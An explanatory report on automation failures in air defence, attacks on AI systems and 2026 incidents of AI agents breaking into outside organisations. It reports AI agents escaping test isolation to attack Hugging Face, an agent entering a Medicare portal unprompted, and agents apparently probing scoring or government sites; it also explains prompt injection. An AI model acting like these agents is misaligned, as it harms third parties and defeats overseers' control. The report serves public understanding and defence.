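Commanders now wanted a second look before any shot, so they put the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning, in Hawley's account, only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that wasn't there and found a US Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed.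 UPI (2003) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his top concerns in his last email home.

The new safeguard had turned an order to get ready into an order to fire, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The official summary differs slightly. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that the command centre had ordered the launch after two batteries both reported a missile. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. But Ding explains that Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft can jointly produce such false tracks, so the second report was much weaker confirmation than it seemed.

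The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission can take longer than crews have to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile, and Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came, but the Air Force could not have known that in advance. Similar limits were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

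### What the Patriot reviews blamed

The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. They included the aircraft's faulty IFF, flight routes planned without regard to the positions of Patriot batteries, and Patriot's rules of engagement, training and classification criteria. The Army had based those criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

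When the defence minister Caplin (2004) presented the findings to Parliament, he said that "no single cause was to blame", but news reports on the same document emphasised different causes. The Independent's *'Friendly fire' protection failed in shot-down Tornado* opened with the aircraft's failed IFF, which suggests repairing British aircraft. FlightGlobal (2004) opened with the wrong classification and named Patriot's criteria, rules and training as key factors, which suggests changing the American missile system.

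The Royal Air Force mostly acted on the causes it controlled. Its recommendations included a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check after take-off. For Patriot, it asked that liaison officers follow up on whatever the Americans decided to do. This was sensible, but it means an institution's reforms are a poor guide to which causes mattered most.

In the United States, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, almost certainly stopping eight and probably the ninth. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one in 20,000 of some 41,000 coalition flights, which sounds reliable, but it is 18% of the eleven targets that Patriot engaged. Both figures are correct. They differ because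 friendly flights far outnumbered missiles, and a similar imbalance explains why most of Michigan's automatic fraud findings were wrong. With only two events, the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

The panel identified three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it after exercises revealed the problem. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control to address this last problem.

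Hawley and Ding both give reasons to doubt that remedy. Ding argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken shot. The military had long required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley says that nobody clearly defined it and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". More operator control could still help if operators also had a working IFF and a better picture of the airspace, both of which the panel wanted. Without those, it would mostly make operators responsible for decisions they had no good way to make.

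An inquiry's scope also affects whom it blames. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that in 2004 a general asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate the accidents because he was worried about what he called a "lack of vigilance" among crews. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Ding reports that the researchers widened the project to cover 20 years of Patriot's development and warned against blaming the operators too much. An Army board, which looked more closely at the final moments, recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight. Central Command eventually decided against disciplining anyone.

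Hawley's view deserves weight because he gave his warning eleven years before the accidents. He says a warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is describing his own vindication, and he admits that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors but not their timing or number. He is fairly pessimistic about the Army's fixes. The Army added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

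### The *Vincennes*: the crew or the software

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 appeared on its radar. Intelligence had pointed to a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. The airliner was climbing, but the crew reported it as an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. About four minutes after it appeared on radar, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

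The Navy's inquiry, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had supplied the correct altitude. Investigators and Congress attributed the accident mainly to human error under stress. They pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to it. This explanation implied that the Navy should prepare crews better for stress and teach them to check their assumptions against the data. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the report's 153 pages and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

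Ding's account starts in the 1970s, when Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, argued that the Aegis display should show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Aegis went to sea without this feature, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments and work out the change in their heads, on paper or with a calculator, during battle. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

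Such limited contact with users was typical of the waterfall model, in which developers complete the requirements, design, programming and testing in turn. Sailors try the product near the end, when changing it is difficult and expensive. Government auditors found that crews in Aegis tests could work out the direction, timing and type of the mock threats. They published this three weeks after the accident but had done their interviews before it, so hindsight did not influence the answers.

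The way Aegis assigned track numbers may also explain why the crew thought the airliner was descending. In a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, which Ding describes, the software gave the airliner a new track number and attached the old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the descending American aircraft. Ding argues that the system should at least have alerted operators to the change. But the reconstruction is not certain, and the crew may instead have mistaken the airliner's falling distance for a falling altitude.

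Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis "worked correctly" that day, which is true in the sense that it had the right altitude for flight 655. It is much less clear that it did its job of informing people under attack. Jaffe's indicator might not have saved the airliner, because a crew convinced that it was under attack could have overlooked that too. But a display that shows directly whether an aircraft is climbing is harder to misread than a series of numbers.

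Ding contrasts his explanation with two older theories, and each of the three implies a different reform. Normal accidents theory holds that some systems are so complex, and their parts affect one another so quickly, that accidents are inevitable. Researchers on high-reliability organisations study groups, such as nuclear submarine crews, that have run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They attribute this record to experienced operators, a habit of learning from failure and the freedom to depart from procedure when necessary.

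| Main cause | What an armed force would change | Where the lesson would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Crew error | Discipline, preparation for stress, practice in questioning assumptions | Crews in similar situations |
| Weak organisation | Longer training, more experienced crews, more discretion for experts | Units with similar staffing and habits |
| Complexity and speed | Simpler systems, more time between detection and firing | Any complex, fast system |
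| Development without users | Early trials with operators, repeated redesign, more flexible contracts | Software bought in the same way |

These explanations can all be partly true. The false track in the F/A-18 case was the kind of unexpected interaction that normal accidents theory describes, but it played no part in the loss of the Tornado. Testers had already identified the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor included it in training. Ding thinks poor development often creates the complexity or confusing controls that the crew later has to cope with.

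His clearest example is Patriot's failure to fire at a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot's software tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. No one in the battery could have solved this by being more sceptical or alert, but regular conversation between crews and programmers might have. Dhahran also shows that failing to fire can kill more people than firing at the wrong target.

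In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker, and ten of its sailors died. The Navy initially blamed the crew and dismissed the ship's top officers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that the touch-screen steering controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy then surveyed its crews, which it could have done before installing the screens, and learned that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. It later announced that it would add physical throttles.

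Waterfall development was the usual way to produce military software, which is a problem for Ding's argument. If many systems built this way never caused a disaster, the method alone cannot explain why these ones failed. Ding offers one contrasting case, an Air Force planning tool for the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, whose developers worked closely with users and repaired an outage within 12 hours. But as he acknowledges, this was a single mission, and a failure would have had different consequences from those in his other cases. He makes a good case that developers should consult operators early, but his evidence does not show how many accidents that would prevent.

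### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. Both systems track threats by radar. Operators can identify targets themselves or let the software do it, and can authorise each shot or let the system fire within set limits unless someone stops it.

The Army and the Navy treated these similar machines very differently. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the Army's training relied on "rote drills". Hawley adds that the training aimed more to certify crews for the duty roster than to develop their skill. The Navy had several qualified officers and sailors help identify each track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. The Navy also warned in a manual that IFF equipment could malfunction,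 and told trainees there that their training would never end.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach eliminates the risk of an accident. Their evidence is enough to establish this, since it includes a serious accident under each approach. Their claim that bias against automation caused harm in the *Vincennes* case is more doubtful, because the crew may not have known that they were contradicting Aegis. If the track numbers confused them or they misread a column of figures, they were trying to follow the machine and failed.

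Showing that doctrine made the difference is harder still, because the systems differed in many other ways. A Patriot battery on land can lose touch with its headquarters, as the one that shot down the Tornado nearly had, while a cruiser carries its command centre with it. The accidents happened 15 years apart and in different wars. The automation also differed more than it first appears. Aegis users could switch on several automatic identification functions separately, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Comparing two systems with at least half a dozen differences cannot establish which difference mattered. Kahn and colleagues also don't count how often each system met friendly or civilian aircraft, so nobody can calculate from their comparison which approach had the lower accident rate.

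The Navy manual is weaker evidence than it looks. It dates from 1991, so it cannot show what the crew of the *Vincennes* had learned by 1988. It also requires crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF reply does not come, and a crew following that instruction could also have shot down the Tornado. A better test would put similar crews on the same system under two sets of rules, in exercises with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft, and count both wrongful shots and missed missiles.

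### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Distrust of a warning system can also prevent a catastrophe. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the command bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He knew that the system was new, he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. He was right, and the satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

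Petrov's decision shows that a person can catch a machine's error even when the stakes are extreme. He had a source of information independent of the satellites, a reason to think a real attack would look different, and a few minutes to decide. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a symbol on a screen, an unanswered query and about one minute. Adding a human check to a system may achieve little if the person doing the checking lacks advantages like Petrov's.

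One success cannot show that distrust is generally a good policy. Petrov made the correct decision, but he later said he had thought the odds were about even. The Cold War had other false alarms, including an American one in 1979 that Ding attributes to training data entering the warning system just as a circuit failed at a ground station. No nuclear attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right every time. Petrov's success therefore does little to distinguish good judgement from blanket disbelief.

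To tell the two apart, a commander would need to know how often an officer recognises a real attack. Fortunately, no such record exists for nuclear warning, but there is a small one for Patriot in 2003. A crew that dismissed every warning would have spared both aircraft but also let through all nine ballistic missiles.

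## Attacks on AI systems and intrusions by AI agents

Patriot misclassified the Tornado by accident, but an enemy pilot who knew its criteria could have chosen a flight path that didn't match them. Because attackers choose the conditions a machine faces, a low failure rate in ordinary use is poor evidence of how it will perform under attack. In 2026 officials also had to deal with AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems without any attacker telling them to.

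### How an attack differs from an error

Suppose the licensing office's software wrongly passes one incomplete form in every 10,000 forms it processes. At 50,000 forms a year, the office can expect about five errors. Then a consultant finds a phrase that makes the software pass any form, and sells it to 500 applicants with incomplete forms. The office now has about 505 errors, although the software hasn't changed and the old rate still holds for everyone else. A test on past forms would not have predicted this, because no past applicant knew the phrase.

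In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Within a day, users had got Tay to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a senior executive at Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that the company had failed to anticipate. Microsoft had been encouraged by XiaoIce, an earlier chatbot that about 40 million people in China were using. XiaoIce had a long record, but its users were different and mostly wanted a conversation, so each chatbot's record was weak evidence about the other.

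In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues compared an image classifier's accuracy on ordinary road signs with its accuracy under attack. The classifier identified 91% of ordinary test signs correctly. The researchers then made small alterations to a real stop sign, which a driver would still have recognised, and filmed it from a moving car. The classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in about 85% of the video frames. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and did not test a car on sale, so the experiment shows that such an attack is possible but not how often drivers will encounter one.

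How much an attack on one system should worry another office therefore depends partly on who could attack that office and what they would gain. Software that reads emails from strangers may face many more attackers than software that reads only forms typed by the office's own clerks.

### Prompt injection

Language models have a weakness of this kind called prompt injection. Someone hides hostile instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model may follow them as though they came from its user. For example, if an official asks an agent to summarise a supplier's letter, the agent could follow instructions that the supplier hid in it.

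The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says many developers misunderstand this attack by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs data entered by an attacker as if it were a command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by making the database handle commands and data separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the NCSC, explains that this remedy isn't available for prompt injection because developers put their own instructions and untrusted text into a single prompt, and current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between the two.

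According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC concluded that it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection fully, and that defenders should concentrate on limiting the damage. *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the centre fears the false comparison with SQL injection could lead to major breaches. An office that expects a complete fix may give an agent more access than it should.

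Some arithmetic supports the NCSC's advice. Suppose a filter cuts an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 1% per attempt. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 65% to about 10%, a worthwhile reduction. Over 500 attempts, however, even the filtered system has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. If the agent has no means of making payments, an attacker cannot get it to make one, regardless of the number of attempts.

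Other national agencies have given similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's digital intelligence agency, warned security chiefs in May that AI systems can open new routes for attackers if they have too much access, rely on untrusted inputs or act automatically without adequate safeguards. On 1 May, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on agents. According to TechNation, the risks it covers include the gradual build-up of access rights and records too obscure to show what an agent did. The agencies advised organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by TinyFish). The guidance applies to agents as a class and explains how to adopt them, without advising against adoption.

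American officials have not agreed on how much a human check can add. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports an October discussion in which Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture said he would not give an agent his own access rights, but doubted that agencies with shrinking budgets could keep a person involved at every step. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human always had to be in the loop.

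Both positions make sense for some tasks. A clerk can approve each payment an agent proposes, but she can't read every web page it uses. If a hidden instruction in one of those pages has changed the agent's advice, the request may still look plausible to her, and she may approve it. Similarly, a Patriot missile crew that saw only a symbol on a screen could confirm a mistaken shot.

### Restricted documents in public ChatGPT

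Sensitive information can also leave a government without any attack. In summer 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were marked "For Official Use Only", a label for sensitive but unclassified material. The upload set off internal security alerts, and CISA's parent department reviewed whether it had exposed government information, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. Politico published the story in January 2026, and Senator Charles Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala about it the following week.

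ChatGPT had not malfunctioned. A more accurate chatbot would not have made those documents any safer, but the same software on a government-controlled server might have been acceptable. The episode is therefore evidence about who may send what information to an outside supplier.

CISA already blocked ChatGPT by default, and Gottumukkala had used it under an authorised temporary exception, according to an agency statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*. The agency also disputed other officials' dates for his use and said he last used it in mid-July 2025. The default block stayed in place. If the rule had a weak point, it was the exception, because it went to the person junior staff would have found hardest to refuse.

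### Agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on the models, and they got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

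*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the attack to two models and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most serious unexpected behaviour the company had seen. It is alarming that 700 agents could act together, but the number is much weaker evidence of how many kinds of model would behave this way, because agents running on the same two models are not independent cases.

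Accounts differ on why the agents did it. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them, not to steal its answers. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, citing MIT Technology Review, says they were looking for solutions to problems they had failed to solve, and that OpenAI's researchers blamed training that had rewarded such behaviour. If the researchers are right, other developers should check what their own training rewards.

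Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations since April, during what Anadolu Agency described as misconfigured tests. It reported a fourth case in September.

A misconfigured test and a model that exceeds its authority can do the same damage, but they need different fixes. Suppose testers tell a model to break into a practice network and accidentally leave it connected to the internet. If the model then attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise, the testers are mostly at fault, and other developers should check their own test set-ups. The model is also at fault if it had to get past a barrier to reach the company, or if it had good evidence that the company was real and continued anyway. At Hugging Face the models did get past a barrier, so a misconfigured test can't be the whole explanation.

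The Medicare agent had no instruction to attack anything. It turned to the portal after failing to get data from another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It did far less damage than the agents at Hugging Face, but it may be the more informative case for a ministry that plans to give agents office work, because the agent was looking up statistics, which is work of that kind.

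Even so, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI said the same of the models in the Hugging Face tests. The two incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often the products on sale would do such things, or that those products are safe, since it is OpenAI itself that claims the public safeguards would have made a difference.

Such incidents appear to be rare. Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory disclosed six in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million evaluations would produce about 43, and the large developers run far more than that. The count includes only the incidents that somebody found, and the rate may be quite different in cybersecurity tests than in office work.

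In September OpenAI also disclosed unexpected behaviour on American government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. Transluce, which evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of impact.

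On 30 November CISA warned that it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers directed AI agents against federal agencies, other levels of government and critical infrastructure. In the alert, quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA said that the agents made attacks faster and more numerous but exploited the same vulnerabilities as before. These attacks are a reason to repair old systems. They are weaker evidence against buying an agent than the Medicare breach is, because the attackers' agents were doing what their users wanted and the Medicare agent was not.

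In October the American agency CISA joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST, the federal standards institute, in publishing voluntary guidance that makes this distinction. According to Lebanon24, the guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and that would undermine controls, policies or human oversight. The definition excludes prompt injection. NIST plans a similar division in its own work, with one project on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction.

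An expert at BeyondTrust, a security company, objected that investigators will struggle to apply the definition because in the first hours they know which account an agent used and what it did, but usually not whether a hidden instruction caused it. BeyondTrust sells products for controlling accounts, so it gains if people accept this objection. The objection is still good for the first hours, when staff have to cut off the agent's access in either case. It is weaker for the later inquiry, when investigators have time to look for a hidden instruction and need to know whether the model would do the same thing without one.

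### Australia's response

Documents released in November 2026 give a timeline of the Medicare breach. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, 92 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the breach and at least 29 to report it, and the government took the last nine to inform the prime minister's office.

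OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message about a day and a half later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. Requiring developers to report promptly would have removed only the 29-day delay. Shortening the other delays would require better detection, at OpenAI and in Canberra, and a quicker route from an agency's inbox to its minister.

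On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). "I want to begin with an apology," he said. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but would now give notice even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

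By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day reviewing old records for more. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia.

KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, which had let it tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier twelve weeks, but it is a single case, described by a company with a strong interest in presenting it well, and it means that an agent had broken in again.

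On 10 November, Prime Minister Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations from the government's rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator with significant penalties. The plans apply to AI developers generally, although only one company's agent had entered the portal. Anthropic's incidents abroad give some support for that scope, since they show that the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI.

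Some of the recommendations are weaker than the headlines suggested. The review asked the government to work out options for a crime of failing to prevent an AI system's offences, and to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't check whether the remedies fit the causes.

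OpenAI will probably face no penalty, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics adds that companies which report promptly will probably get some protection from the new penalties. Such protection seems necessary if the government depends on developers to report their own incidents. But if the deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, a company that never searches its records has no deadline to meet. The government intends to let the planned regulator test models itself, which could reduce this problem.

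None of this was a retreat from AI. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said Australia could not run away from the technology and had to engage with the leading developers to shape it.

### American inquiries and promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AP's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports the investigation alongside the recent intrusions. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began it before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. The incidents therefore can't explain why the FTC started investigating, though they may since have changed what investigators ask.

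The investigation also covers METR, one of the few outside organisations to have examined the Hugging Face attack. The FTC plans to issue legally binding demands for documents and testimony, according to MK.ru's *Власти США пошли в наступление* (2026). Ferguson warned large companies against promoting rules that only they could afford to follow. Keith reports that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violation.

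In the Senate, Josh Hawley opened a narrower inquiry in September, into OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach, as Axios reported.

The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, one day before the FTC news, leading technology executives signed what Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls a self-regulatory accord. The accord commits their companies to outside audits but is not legally binding. A few days earlier, President Trump had said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The companies slowed down more than the government asked; OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training.

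The October guidance was also voluntary. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. They include keeping records that an agent cannot alter and saving the actions it attempted but could not carry out. Blocked attempts do no harm, but they are early evidence of what the agent would do if the barriers failed. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that CISA and the NSA also urged developers to strengthen the isolated environments in which they test models. That advice closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it would have helped less with the Medicare agent, whose research task involved using the internet.

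| Response | Legal force | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney hearing | None; public questioning | AI generally, with OpenAI's breaches prominent |
| Australian review | Legislation planned for 2027 | AI developers as a class |
| FTC investigation | Binding demands for evidence | AI companies, and METR |
| Hawley's inquiry | No new rule | One company, OpenAI |
| White House accord | None | The companies that signed |
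| NIST, CISA and NSA practices | None | Agents as a class, mainly during training and testing |

### Restrictions on use

In the strictest American order of the year, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies on 24 July to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and to remove any they already had. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the main reasons were that DeepSeek stores data in China and could pass on what officials type. The order also covers other firms' tools built on DeepSeek. Agencies can apply for exceptions, and the department will review the order every year. The order had nothing to do with runaway agents, so an official who counts it among the reactions to the Hugging Face incident will overestimate how far the government has turned against agents.

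Banks responded more directly to the agent incidents. Several large and mid-sized American banks have tightened the limits on their own agents, although no bank had suffered such an incident, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). Some formed teams to study how the OpenAI models had got past their restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses. The banks now keep agents further from critical systems and passwords, limit how long an agent can work, and record what each agent does and whether a person approved it.

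The banks have kept using agents, but they are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect an agent and testing other ways to process loans and detect fraud in case they have to do so. They restrict all agents, with limits that depend on what each agent can access, which is close to what the national cyber agencies had recommended in May. One of Reuters' sources said that the Hugging Face attack had also made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest AI models. If so, one company's experimental models made banks warier of models that had no part in the attack, but a single anonymous source can't show how many banks reacted this way or whether they were wrong to.

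## How one failure lowers trust in other systems

The banks that tightened the limits on their AI agents in 2026 were reacting to a failure at another company. Researchers call it spillover when one system's behaviour changes people's trust in another. They usually study it by describing or showing a failure to people and then asking about their trust in a system that had no part in it. An experiment can separate the effect of the failure from the effects of other events at the time, which nobody can do for the banks.

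### Trust in the system that failed

The best-known experiments concern trust in the same algorithm that made the mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five, with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, people in a university laboratory played admissions officers for a business school. They used test scores, work experience and other details from real past students' applications to predict how well those students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants first saw how the model did on 15 students, some saw how their own predictions did, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, earning a bonus of a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

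In all five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model did better than the people. Yet participants who had watched it work were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had just seen it outperform them. The researchers think people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who picks a slow detour herself will probably dismiss the mistake, but she may stop using a navigation device that sent her the same way.

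Some of that loss of confidence may have been reasonable. The participants had read that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model, so those who never saw its forecasts may have expected too much of it, while those who did may have judged it more accurately. Their mistake was then choosing the worse forecaster, which on average cost them money.

Later experiments limited the claim. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews several of them. Berger and colleagues found in 2021 that an algorithm that could learn lost no more trust than a human adviser. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people could prefer algorithms to humans for numerical estimates. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Participants in the 2015 experiment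 had to use the algorithm for all ten predictions or for none. The head of a licensing office can keep the software and let a clerk correct it, so she may be less inclined to abandon it than those participants were.

### From one government algorithm to another

Longoni and colleagues studied how one algorithm's failure affects trust in another. In 13 experiments with 3,724 people, they found that people generalise an algorithm's failure more widely than a person's, an effect they call algorithmic transference. They registered the plan for each experiment in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

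In the first experiment, 205 people recruited online read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, whose home care Arkansas had cut. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half read that a person had. Participants then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, working for the state of Kentucky would get disability benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

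That gap is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human-failure story about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. People who read about a human failure were also fairly pessimistic about Kentucky. The gap was about the same size in a sample matched to the American population and among people who had trained or worked in technology.

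| Failure in the story | Participants | Next algorithm | Next person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home care hours, Arkansas | 205, recruited online | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.48 |
| Benefit payments, Britain | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.51 |
| Fraud findings, Michigan | 202, with technology backgrounds | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.52 |
| Unemployment benefits, Michigan, with a typical error rate given | 502, recruited online | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.67 |
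| The same, in a second experiment | 403 in this version and the next | 5.28 | 4.39 | 0.89 |
| The same, with a note that the states' systems differ | | 4.64 | 4.45 | 0.19 |

Longoni and colleagues explain the gap by perceived similarity. They argue that people see algorithms as more alike than humans, and so treat one algorithm's failure as typical of the rest. In the experiment with 502 participants, participants rated algorithms 5.60 out of 7 for similarity to one another, and human workers doing the same job 4.46. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, attributed 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap to perceived similarity. The remaining 0.19 was too small to distinguish from zero. But participants rated similarity after they had predicted the next failure. Someone who had just said that Arkansas's algorithm would fail like Michigan's may have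 called algorithms alike to be consistent.

The next experiment avoids that problem because the researchers changed people's beliefs about similarity directly. They told some participants that different states used different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common. The average prediction for the next algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the 4.45 for the next person. One sentence in the article describes this fall as a rise. The note was heavy-handed, and some participants may have guessed from it what answer the researchers wanted.

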